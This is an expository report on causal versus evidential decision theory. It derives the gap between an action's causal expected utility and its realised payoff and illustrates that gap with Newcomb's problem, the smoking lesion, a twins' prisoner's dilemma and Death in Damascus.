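# When the expected utility of an action differs from what taking it yields: causal decision theory and payoffs that can be looked up

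## Asking an environment what another action would have paid

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its options will lead to. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Since the 1970s philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities to use when calculating an action's expected utility. For whatever the agent's choice cannot affect, causal decision theorists use the agent's probabilities from before the choice. Evidential decision theorists first update those probabilities on the assumption that the agent takes the action. The two methods usually give the same number. They differ when a choice is evidence about something it does not cause, most sharply when somebody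 has predicted the choice and set the payoffs based on that prediction. The expected utility that a causal decision theorist assigns to an action can then differ systematically from the average payoff agents receive when they take it. Philosophers dispute whether this counts against causal decision theory, and the dispute is easiest to follow where anyone can check afterwards what the other actions would have yielded.

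### Boxes and patients

Suppose a host puts money into a red box and a blue box, closes both and leaves. An agent may take one box. It takes the red box and finds $30, then opens the blue box and finds $50. The agent now knows, without needing any theory, that taking the blue box would have paid $50.

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use boxes like these to introduce the actual value of an option, which is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. In this report, "objective counterfactual" is a working label for the payoff that an untaken action would have had, where the environment fixes that payoff and anyone can check it. Philosophers tend to speak of actual or objective value, statisticians of potential outcomes, and people who study learning algorithms of full-information feedback. To query the environment is to look up the payoff that a given action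 would have had, holding fixed everything settled before the choice, as when someone lifts the lid of the blue box.

In most real decisions, nobody can look up what another action would have yielded. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) starts from a physician who must give a patient either a standard treatment or an experimental drug. Ideally the physician would give the drug only to patients who would survive with it and die without it. No physician can follow that policy, because each patient gets one treatment and shows one outcome. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and trace it to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live four more years on the standard treatment and one more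 year after a new surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see her live four more years but never learn that she would have lived only one after the surgery.

After the agent takes the red box, the blue box still holds its $50, so we can look inside to see what taking it would have paid. We can't check what a different choice would have led to for Joyce in the same way, because nobody can go back to the day of the operation.

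### What a query holds fixed

The state K is everything already settled when the agent acts. In the example, K is "$30 in red, $50 in blue". The payoff of action a in state K is u(a,K). An environment that allows queries returns u(a,K) for any action a, whether or not the agent took it.

The state K has to leave out anything the agent's choice can influence, as a case from Spencer and Wells shows. An extortionist, known to keep his word, offers to leave a moviegoer's windshield alone for $10 and promises to smash it otherwise. A new windshield costs $1,000. She refuses and comes back to broken glass. If we hold the broken glass fixed, paying would have lost her $1,010 instead of $1,000, so refusing looks wise. But had she paid, the glass would have been whole and she would have lost only $10. K should therefore include the extortionist's intention to do as he said, but not the condition of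 the windshield.

The philosopher David Lewis built this requirement into his version of causal decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, his states are "dependency hypotheses", which fully specify how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts.

A second difficulty arises when a payoff depends on chance. If someone will flip a coin only when the agent accepts a bet, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed had the agent declined. Spencer and Wells assume that every option has a definite result, and concede in a note that without this assumption an unchosen option might have no actual value. An environment can avoid the problem by fixing the result of the flip in advance, as a simulation with stored random numbers does. It could also return the average payoff, weighted by the coin's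 chances, but the answer would no longer be what would have happened on this occasion. The difficulty does not arise when the payoffs are money in boxes.

### A program with the agent inside it

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives a more exact instance. It represents the world as a program, W, that returns a description of what happened. The agent is another program, A, inside W. In the simplest example, W returns $20 if A outputs 0, and $15 otherwise.

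Beside W they place a second program, W_A(a), which takes an action as its input and returns what would happen if the agent's output were a. In the example W_A(0) is $20 and W_A(1) is $15. One condition ties the two programs together:

W() = W_A(A())

The actual world is the counterfactual world for the action the agent takes. Statisticians make the same assumption about patients when they write Y = Y(D), which means that the observed outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment the patient got. A physician cannot evaluate Y at the other treatment, but anyone with the program can run W_A on any input.

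The condition constrains W_A only at the action the agent takes. If the agent always outputs 0, a program that returns $20 for action 0 and a million dollars for action 1 also satisfies it. The right answer for action 1 is $15 because of how the world program works, so W_A has to copy those workings with the agent's output replaced.

The "oracle" of the title addresses a circularity. A predictor inside W may run the agent's program to forecast its output, while the agent's program reasons about W, including the predictor. If each simulated the other, the simulation would never end. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore give every program access to an idealised device, the reflective oracle, which reports whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is above or below a given threshold. Where a fixed answer would produce a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. Suppose a program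 uses the oracle to find out whether it is more likely to output 0 or 1, then outputs the opposite. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is false.

The agent can use this device to find the action with the highest expected value of u(W_A(a)), which is the action causal decision theory recommends. If the world program uses random numbers, a query about a finished run must reuse the numbers drawn in that run. Otherwise, it will describe a new random draw instead of the one the agent faced.

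### Three averages

The agent does not know K before it acts. It has credences, or degrees of belief, P(K), and may also have a credence P(a) that it will take action a. Three averages follow.

Causal expected utility weights each state by the agent's credence in it before it learns what it will do:

C(a) = Σ_K P(K) × u(a,K)

Conditional expected utility uses the credences that the agent would have on learning that it takes a:

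V(a) = Σ_K P(K | a) × u(a,K)

Realised expected utility is the average payoff of whichever action the agent does take:

R = Σ_a P(a) × V(a)

Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the action with the highest C(a), and under evidential decision theory (EDT), the action with the highest V(a). Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, attribute the whole difference to the weight on the hidden state, which is P(K) in CDT and P(K | a) in EDT. In their account, a defender of CDT holds that an action under my control should not change my beliefs about things it does not affect. A defender of EDT answers that if I am more likely to take the action in some states than in others, taking it is evidence about the state, regardless of what causes what.

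Suppose an agent faces the same kind of choice a thousand times, and somebody queries the result of every action each time. If the agent's credences match the frequencies, C(a) is the average of all thousand results for action a, and V(a) is the average over only the runs in which the agent took a. A difference between them is a selection effect and does not require the agent to be wrong about anything.

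So C(a) is plausibly the agent's best estimate, before choosing, of what a query about a will return. Spencer and Wells note that causal expected value is the unconditional expectation of actual value, while evidential expected value is the conditional expectation. This matters to CDT's defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2022 paper by Bacon, who argues that only followers of CDT maximise the expectation of actual value. *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* goes further and argues that EDT is incompatible with options having objective values at all. Its authors disagree about what to conclude, and one of them is inclined to give up objective values, which is hard to do in Newcomb's problem because the contents of the boxes are already fixed.

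Some philosophers deny that an agent can have credences about its own present choice, because they think it can't predict a choice while deliberating about it. Spencer and Wells think an agent can have such credences. This disagreement matters here because V(a) is undefined when P(a) is zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability.

### Deriving the gap

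Define the gap for an action as C(a) minus V(a). A positive gap means that causal expected utility promises more than taking the action yields. Write E[x | y] for the average of x given y, and split the runs into those in which the agent takes a and those in which it does not. The average over all runs is then

C(a) = P(a) × V(a) + P(not a) × E[u(a,K) | not a]

Since P(a) and P(not a) add up to one, V(a) can be split the same way:

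V(a) = P(a) × V(a) + P(not a) × V(a)

Subtract the second line from the first. The terms with P(a) cancel, and V(a) is the same thing as E[u(a,K) | a], so

C(a) − V(a) = P(not a) × (E[u(a,K) | not a] − E[u(a,K) | a])

The bracketed term compares what action a would have yielded when the agent didn't take it with what it yielded when the agent did. For boxes, this means comparing the average contents of the red box when the agent leaves it with the average when the agent takes it.

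Suppose the host guesses which box the agent will take, then puts $100 in one box and leaves the other empty. His guess is right 80% of the time, whichever box the agent takes. A friendly host puts the money in the box he expects the agent to take, and a hostile host puts it in the other.

| Host | P(red) | Red when taken, V(red) | Red when left | C(red) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.5 | $80 | $20 | $50 | −$30 |
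| Hostile | 0.5 | $20 | $80 | $50 | +$30 |
| Hostile | 0.9 | $20 | $80 | $26 | +$6 |
| Hostile | 0.99 | $20 | $80 | $20.60 | +$0.60 |
| Tosses a coin | any | $50 | $50 | $50 | $0 |

When the host tosses a coin, the gap is zero because the state is independent of the choice. The gap is also zero when the agent already knows K, because it then learns nothing more about the boxes from its own choice. Schwarz reports the corresponding point from Lewis that the two expected utilities plausibly agree given any one dependency hypothesis.

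A model can also make predictions independent of actions in a less obvious way. Fallenstein and colleagues treat separate calls to their oracle as independent, so a predictor in their model that runs a randomising agent's program gets a fresh draw. The predictor can learn the agent's probabilities but not which action the agent will take this time, so the gap between an action's expected utility and what taking it yields stays at zero. A gap can arise only if the predictor has information about the particular choice.

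As the agent becomes certain that it will take red, P(not red) and the gap for red both fall towards zero, but the gap for blue remains large. With a hostile host and a 99% chance of red, C(blue) is $79.40 while V(blue) is $20, a gap of $59.40. The $79.40 figure is accurate in one sense, because in the runs where the agent takes red, it can open the blue box and will find $80 on average. When it takes blue, however, it will find an average of only $20.

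The sign of the difference depends on whether the action tends to be chosen in states where it yields more or in states where it yields less. Causal expected utility underestimates what taking the box yields under the friendly host and overestimates it under the hostile host. The same arithmetic applies to any correlation between choice and state, whatever the host's motives and even without a predictor.

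### Averaging over the agent's own choices

The gap belongs to a single action. To see how far the agent's takings differ overall from what causal expected utility promised, weight each action's gap by the probability of taking it. Let T(a) equal 1 when the agent takes a and 0 when it does not. The average of T(a) is P(a), which gives

P(a) × V(a) = E[T(a) × u(a,K)]

P(a) × C(a) = E[T(a)] × E[u(a,K)]

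The first line minus the second is the covariance of T(a) and u(a,K): the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. Summing over actions,

Σ_a P(a) × (C(a) − V(a)) = − Σ_a Cov(T(a), u(a,K))

We can check this against the hostile host example again. At even odds, each box contributes a covariance of −15, so the average gap is $30, with the agent expecting $50 and collecting $20. At 90% for red, each covariance is −5.4 and the average gap is $10.80. The agent's causal expected utilities, weighted by its odds, now come to only $30.80, so greater certainty has made its forecast more accurate, but it still collects $20.

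With two actions, a and b, the sum of covariances reduces to Cov(T(a), u(a,K) − u(b,K)). The covariance depends on whether the agent tends to take a when a's advantage over b is larger. If a beats b by the same amount in every state, as in Newcomb's problem, the covariance is zero and the two actions' gaps cancel on average, however large each is.

### Umbrellas, clouds and genes

In everyday decisions, the gap is normally zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose she assigns a utility of 6 to rain with the umbrella, 7 to a dry walk with it, 0 to rain without it and 10 to a dry walk without it, and thinks rain is 30% likely.

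C(take) = 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7

C(leave) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7

The weather doesn't depend on a prediction of whether she will carry an umbrella, so learning her own choice leaves her probability of rain at 30%. V(take) is therefore also 6.7, and V(leave) is also 7. Under both CDT and EDT, she should leave the umbrella at home. It is also easy to find out what the other action would have paid: if she walked through a shower without the umbrella, she knows that taking it would have given her 6.

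P(K) has to mean the agent's credences at the moment of choice, given all its evidence. Suppose half the days are cloudy, with a 60% chance of rain, and the rest are clear and dry. She looks out of the window and takes the umbrella only when it is cloudy, so her choice is correlated with the weather. Over the year, taking it yields 6.4 on average, but its expected utility is 6.7 if calculated from the chance of rain across all days. For leaving it, the figures are 10 and 7. These gaps come from using the credences she had before she looked. Once she has seen cloud, her credence in rain is 0.6, and taking the umbrella is worth 6.4 by either method.

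A harder case also needs no predictor. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a story promoted by tobacco companies, in which smoking does not cause cancer but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Let smoking have utility 1 and cancer −10, and let the agent's credence in cancer be 0.8 given that it smokes and 0.2 given that it does not. Then V(smoke) is −7 and V(abstain) is −2. If the agent is evenly split about what it will do, its overall credence in cancer is 0.5, so C(smoke) is −4 and C(abstain) is −5. The difference C − V is therefore +3 for smoking and −3 for abstaining, and EDT recommends abstaining while CDT recommends smoking.

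Causal expected utility is a poor forecast of how smokers fare here, yet many people think CDT gives the right advice. If smokers could query the environment, every one of them would learn that abstaining would have left them exactly one unit worse off. A gap between C(a) and V(a) therefore doesn't by itself refute CDT.

Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defence. If the gene leads to smoking by producing a desire to smoke, an agent that feels the desire already has the evidence, and lighting the cigarette adds none. Its credence in cancer is then the same whether it smokes or not, so EDT, like causal decision theory, recommends smoking. But this defence requires the agent to notice whatever drives its choice. A predictor who scanned the agent's brain the night before may have picked up something the agent cannot detect by introspection, and then the choice remains evidence about what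 is in the boxes.

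## Newcomb's problem when the boxes are opened afterwards

In 1960, the physicist William Newcomb thought of the best-known case of a predictor filling boxes. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already guessed which the agent will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

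Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which choice it is. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers favored taking both boxes and 31.2% favored taking one.

### One dollar and ten dollars

The researcher Abram Demski uses smaller sums in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. The small box holds $1, the big box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is never wrong.

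| What the predictor expected | Big box | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $10 | $10 | $11 |
| Two-boxing | empty | $0 | $1 |

Let p be the agent's credence that it will one-box. Since the predictor is perfect, p is also its credence that the big box is full. The causal expected utilities are therefore

C(one-box) = 10p

C(two-box) = 1 + 10p

On learning that it one-boxes, the agent would be sure that the big box is full, and on learning that it two-boxes, sure that it is empty. So

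V(one-box) = 10

V(two-box) = 1

CDT recommends two-boxing by a margin of $1, whatever p is, and EDT recommends one-boxing by a margin of $9. Demski treats the two pairs of figures as rival hypotheses about what each action would pay. He points out that if the agent is nearly certain what it will do, the hypotheses give nearly the same value for that action and differ substantially only for the other. At p = 0.01, for example, two-boxing is worth $1.10 on the CDT hypothesis and $1 on the EDT one, while one-boxing is worth $0.10 on the CDT hypothesis and $10 on the EDT one.

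Suppose someone opens both boxes after the choice. If the agent one-boxed, it has $10 and the small box still holds $1, so two-boxing would have paid $11. If it two-boxed, it has $1 and the big box was empty, so one-boxing would have paid nothing. In both cases, opening the boxes shows that two-boxing pays $1 more than one-boxing.

Nobody collects the $11 or the $0, because either would require the predictor to make a mistake. Some philosophers conclude that with a perfect predictor the agent is choosing only between $10 and $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, citing Howard Sobel, that a one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes. Opening the boxes confirms this, because the extra dollar is visible, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should have let that dollar guide the choice.

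### Dominance, and a friend who knows

One action dominates another if it is better in every state. Eells gives the dominance argument for taking both boxes in *Rational Decision and Causality*. The agent's act has no effect on whether the million is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether it is there or not. The argument doesn't use probabilities, so p makes no difference to CDT's recommendation.

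But reasoning of this kind can go wrong. Suppose a student argues that she shouldn't study because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it. Her argument ignores the fact that studying makes her more likely to pass. According to Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, each side in the Newcomb debate accuses the other of something like her mistake. Evidential decision theorists accept such reasoning only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and the contents of the big box are not. Causal decision theorists require only that the acts have no influence on the states, and neither choice influences what is in the box.

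How we divide up the states also matters. If the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", one-boxing pays $10 or $0 and two-boxing pays $1 or $11, so neither dominates. The prediction is certain to be right, and weighting the payoffs by that certainty gives $10 and $1, the evidential figures. But given what the predictor has already done, whether the prediction is right depends on what the agent does now, so, like the moviegoer's windshield, it can't be part of K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that causal decision theorists can still use this division if they use the probability that the prediction would be right if the agent took each action. That probability is p for one-boxing and 1 − p for two-boxing. Two-boxing is then worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 11, which is 1 + 10p again.

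A more intuitive argument for two-boxing involves a friend who has seen inside the big box. In the textbook's version, she helped prepare the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent better off. She will signal "both" either way, because $1 is better than nothing if the big box is empty, and $11 is better than $10 if it is full. The agent can therefore follow her advice without looking at the signal, or even without having such a friend. The textbook traces the point to Nozick.

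The friend in effect answers a query before the choice instead of after it. Once the agent knows what is in the big box, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT recommends two-boxing whatever the agent has seen. An evidential decision theorist who expects to look therefore expects to two-box, and so expects the big box to be empty. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells calculates the cost for the original sums and a predictor that is right 90% of the time. The agent expects $900,000 if it chooses without looking and $101,000 if it looks first, so it would pay up to $799,000 not to see inside the box.

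Looking is harmless for a causal decision theorist. In a 2024 paper cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen argues that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. But Wells concedes that evidential decision theorists who pay a modest fee to avoid looking end up richer, on average, than causal decision theorists who look for free.

### Two kinds of expected utility

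In a 1972 letter to Lewis, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested how expected utility could agree with dominance here. Instead of the probability of a state given an act, the agent should use the probability of a conditional: if I did this, that state would obtain. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the proposal. They distinguished an action's "value", V, from its "utility", U. Value measures how welcome the news would be that one is taking the action, and utility measures how well the action would serve one's goals. For an action a and possible states S,

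U(a) = Σ_S P(if the agent did a, S would obtain) × u(a,S)

In Newcomb's problem the choice does not influence the prediction, so the probability that the big box would be full if the agent one-boxed is just the probability that it is full. The same is true for two-boxing. Gibbard and Harper's U is therefore 10p for one-boxing and 1 + 10p for two-boxing, the same as C. Their V is the conditional expected utility defined earlier. They argued that U is the genuine expected utility.

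In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis says that one-boxers and two-boxers are persuaded by different sentences. With Demski's dollar amounts, one-boxers are persuaded by "if I take one box, I will get $10, and if I take both, I will get $1", and two-boxers by "if I took only one box, I would be $1 poorer than I will be after taking both". Both sentences are true. We could confirm the first by looking at past players' winnings, and the second by opening the boxes.

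The two-boxers' sentence is false on one reading. Someone might say that if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so there would have been $10 inside. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual because it revises the past to fit the supposed choice, and Lewis sets such readings aside. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what would happen if you took a box that is in fact empty. He thinks the natural answer in English is that you would get an empty box, but he grants that a backtracking reading may become available when the predictor is highly reliable.

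A query as defined here never backtracks, because it holds fixed everything settled before the choice. This definition guarantees that queries will support two-boxing. A one-boxer can accept the answer to every query and still deny that a rational agent should aim to do well as measured by queries.

### Two errors that cancel

Subtracting V from C gives the gap for each action:

Gap(one-box) = 10p − 10 = −10(1 − p)

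Gap(two-box) = 1 + 10p − 1 = 10p

Causal expected utility underestimates what one-boxers get and overestimates what two-boxers get. To find the average error, weight each gap by the probability of the action:

p × (−10(1 − p)) + (1 − p) × 10p = 0

| p | C(one-box) | Gap | C(two-box) | Gap | Average forecast | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1 | −$9 | $2 | +$1 | $1.90 | $1.90 |
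| 0.5 | $5 | −$5 | $6 | +$5 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.9 | $9 | −$1 | $10 | +$9 | $9.10 | $9.10 |

The errors cancel, as the covariance formula implies, because two-boxing beats one-boxing by the same $1 in every state.

If the predictor is imperfect but is right with probability r whichever action the agent takes, both gaps are multiplied by 2r − 1 and still cancel. With Wells's 90% predictor, the original sums and an agent evenly split between the actions, the causal expected utilities are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Taking these actions yields $900,000 and $101,000 on average, so the gaps are −$400,000 and +$400,000.

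One serious charge against CDT is that an agent who follows it will accept deals that predictably return less than the agent expected. Newcomb's problem is weak evidence for that charge. An agent known to follow CDT will two-box, and if it knows this about itself, p is close to zero. It then expects about $1 from two-boxing and gets $1. The low value it assigns to one-boxing also proves accurate, because it finds nothing when it opens the big box. Lewis writes on behalf of two-boxers that "we knew what to expect."

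An agent at p = 0.5 that two-boxes expects $6 but gets $1. But an agent that really is evenly split will one-box just as often, and then it gets $5 more than it expected. To fault its choices, a critic has to compare the $10 that one-boxers get with the $1 that two-boxers get. That comparison uses V, and causal decision theorists deny that an agent should maximise V.

In closely related problems, the cancellation is only partial. Gibbard and Harper, and separately Lewis, noticed that a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike is a Newcomb problem for each of them. In the textbook's version, both prisoners serve 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 8 years. If each prisoner is equally likely to confess or stay silent, and there is an 80% chance that the other makes the same choice, then, counting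 years in prison as negative, confessing has C = −2.5 and V = −4, while staying silent has C = −4.5 and V = −2.4. The gap C − V is +1.5 for confessing and −2.1 for staying silent, for an average of −0.3.

So the agent serves 0.3 years less, on average, than its causal expected utilities imply. Confessing saves 3 years when the partner confesses and only 1 when the partner is silent, and the agent tends to confess when that saves more. With the hostile host's boxes the correlation was reversed, so causal expected utility was too high on average. Neither Newcomb's problem nor the twins' dilemma has this feature.

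### "Why ain't you rich?"

One-boxers have a simpler objection. They ask why, if two-boxing is the rational choice, two-boxers keep getting $1 while one-boxers get $10.

Two-boxers reply that they never had the chance to win $10. When a typical two-boxer chose, the big box was empty, so the options were $0 and $1. A typical one-boxer was choosing between $10 and $11, and took the smaller sum. Schwarz's textbook compares one-boxers to people who fly business class. They are richer on average than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich. Gibbard and Harper, whom Lewis quotes, conclude that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

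Wells gives the fullest version of this reply. He imagines a game called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box only for people judged to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets rich, while Green takes both and stays poor. Nobody would infer that Blue chooses well, since Blue leaves $1,000 behind every time. Wells thinks the same is true of one-boxers if the predictor works from a brain scan. In his view, they get rich because they tend to have the neural property that the predictor rewards.

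The analogy is good but not perfect. Blue knows the colour of Blue's eyes, so taking one box is no evidence about the money, and Wells notes that EDT recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb as well. Eye colour also has nothing to do with how a person reasons about boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to whatever leads the agent to choose as it does, which may well include the reasoning whose merits are in dispute. I think most of the disagreement is about whether to count that as part of the agent's bad luck or part of its bad decision.

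Whether one-boxers or two-boxers do better depends on how we measure their success. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the debate as a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer concludes that the mark of rationality is the wealth an agent creates over the long run, not the wealth it ends up with. Schwarz makes a related point about a version with two transparent boxes. Taking both boxes is better whether the agent sees the million or sees that it is missing. One-boxers do better only if we also count the fact that they find the million more often.

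Could a predictor turn the tables, and make evidential decision theorists foreseeably poor? Lewis tried to construct such a case and found that he couldn't. Imagine a predictor who announces that he will fill the big box only if he expects the agent to do what EDT calls irrational. With Demski's sums, EDT favours one-boxing when the agent's credence that the big box is full is more than 0.1 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. There are three possibilities:

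- If EDT favours two-boxing, the predictor rewards one-boxing. One-boxing is then strong evidence of $10, so EDT favours one-boxing after all.
- If EDT favours one-boxing, the predictor rewards two-boxing, so EDT favours two-boxing after all.
- If EDT is indifferent, neither choice is irrational and the big box is always empty. Two-boxing is then better by $1, so EDT is not indifferent.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such predictor can exist. Expecting a reward to go with an action raises the action's V. Lewis concluded that the debate is a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently hold that their riches prove something and two-boxers can consistently deny it. Bales, in *Richness and rationality*, also argues that the complaint doesn't settle whether CDT is right. Wells adds that one common version of the complaint, that a rational agent maximises its expected return, begs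 the question because an action's expected return is its V.

Lewis's proof covers a single choice. Wells avoids it with a case that has two choices in a row. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has guessed which the agent will do and set a light. The light is on if the box has the cheque and the guess was "free", and off if it has the bill and the guess was "pay". Otherwise a second coin toss sets it. The agent can look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

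Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent sees that the light is on. If it pays for the box, the box must contain the cheque, for a net gain of $3,000. If it takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance of the bill, and V is about $2,667. EDT therefore recommends paying. If the light is off, paying has a V of about −$3,667 and taking the box for free has a V of −$4,000, so EDT again recommends paying. An agent following EDT that foresees this expects to lose $2,000 if it looks, so it prefers to pay the $2,000 fee and then take the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. An agent following CDT looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

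Here a fair coin determines what is in the box for everyone, so evidential decision theorists can't say they end up poorer because they were given worse boxes. They can point out that an EDT agent able to bind itself in advance to take the box for free would also make $1,000. The agent loses money because it can't trust its later self, which is a different failing from the one that one-boxers allege against CDT.

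### A lesion in place of a predictor

The tobacco story from the previous section has a standard form in which a lesion causes both smoking and illness. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. The lesion lowers utility by 100 and smoking raises it by 5. So half of all people smoke, and the chance of having the lesion is 80% for smokers and 20% for everyone else.

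| | With lesion | Without lesion | C | V | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −95 | 5 | −45 | −75 | +30 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 | −50 | −20 | −30 |

The arithmetic has the same form as in Newcomb's problem. Smoking adds a fixed bonus in every state, as the small box does, and the two gaps cancel. An abstainer could ask a smoker, "If you're so smart, why aren't you well?" But here, as with the smoking gene, most people who write about the case side with CDT.

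One-boxers can respond that the cases differ once we compare theories instead of acts. Suppose that half the followers of each theory have the lesion. If everyone who follows EDT abstains, they average −50. If everyone who follows CDT smokes, they average −45. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT average $10 and followers of CDT average $1. Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* likewise holds that "why ain't you rich?" has no force against CDT in the lesion case. Demski also thinks the case is ill-posed, because it assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but if they all followed EDT they would all abstain.

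The tickle defence, which allows an agent that feels the craving to smoke under EDT, may also support two-boxing, which one-boxers reject. Eells applied the defence to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows what those are, the agent learns nothing more about the boxes from its choice, and EDT recommends two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including Paul Horwich's point that an agent may know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce its choice.

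Demski revises the lesion case by using robots that can't feel any tickle. Smoking is worth +10 to the half that enjoy it and −1 to the other half. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that enjoys smoking, whether or not it smokes, and being destroyed is worth −100 to the robot. The robots use their tastes to calculate what to do, but they know only what they can infer about those tastes from their own actions. Each robot also occasionally smokes at random.

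CDT recommends smoking to a robot that enjoys it, since smoking adds 10 and has no effect on the hunter. Under EDT, smoking counts as evidence of being on the list. If these robots smoked freely, the evidence would be strong enough to deter them, and if they smoked no more than the others, there would be no such evidence. With equal numbers of each type, they end up smoking at one and a half times the random rate. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being on the list, and both actions have a V of −50. Nearly all of these robots give up the 10 units, and the hunter destroys the robots anyway.

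Demski admits that this is a bad way to design a robot, and a reader of his post used the same ignorance in an objection to CDT. In the reader's version, a robot that enjoys smoking gets 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it and −90 if not. Abstaining gives it 0. The robot assigns even odds to being on the list, so CDT values smoking at −40 and recommends abstaining. But every robot of this type is on the list, so a query would show each one that smoking would have yielded 10.

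## Fleeing a Death who has predicted where you go (Death in Damascus)

In Newcomb's problem, causal expected utility is too low for one action and too high for the other, and the two errors cancel. Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper also contains a case in which it is too high for both actions. They adapted the case from an old story. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces that story through Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* (1933) back to at least the ninth century.

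A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

Gibbard and Harper add an appointment book. Weeks in advance, Death writes down the city where he predicts the man will be, and his predictions are highly reliable. The man dies if he is in the city written in the book and lives if he is in the other one. He knows how the book works, but not which city is written in it. Let survival be worth 100 and death 0.

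| The book says | Going to Aleppo | Staying in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 100 |
| Damascus | 100 | 0 |

The payoffs have the same pattern as the hostile host's boxes. Neither city dominates the other, so a follower of CDT can't ignore the probabilities as a two-boxer can. Let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, and suppose for simplicity that Death is never wrong. Then p is also his credence that the book says Aleppo, and

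C(Aleppo) = 100(1 − p)

C(Damascus) = 100p

V(Aleppo) = V(Damascus) = 0

If the man is evenly split, each city has a causal expected utility of 50, but he gets 0 whichever he chooses. The gap between expected utility and payoff is positive for both cities, so the gaps can't cancel. If p is the probability that he goes to Damascus, the probability-weighted average gap is 200p(1 − p), or 50 at even odds. If Death is right only 99% of the time, each city still has a causal expected utility of 50 at even odds, but the man gets 1 on average.

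In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by the same amount in every state. Here the better city depends on the state, and the man goes to Aleppo in exactly the states where Aleppo is worse by 100.

Here, a query means reading the book. If the man dies in Aleppo, the book shows that he would have been safe in Damascus, and if he dies in Damascus, it shows that he would have been safe in Aleppo. At even odds, queries about either city return 100 half the time and 0 half the time. The causal expected utility of 50 is therefore an accurate forecast of the average query result, but queries return 100 only for the city he didn't choose.

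### Each city makes the other look safe

Suppose the man starts to lean towards Aleppo.

| p | C(Aleppo) | C(Damascus) | Average forecast | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | 1.98 | 0 |

As he becomes sure he will go to Aleppo, the gap for Aleppo closes, and CDT correctly values going there at almost nothing. But Damascus now looks almost safe, so CDT recommends staying. If he decides to stay, p falls towards zero and the two values swap. Philosophers call this decision instability.

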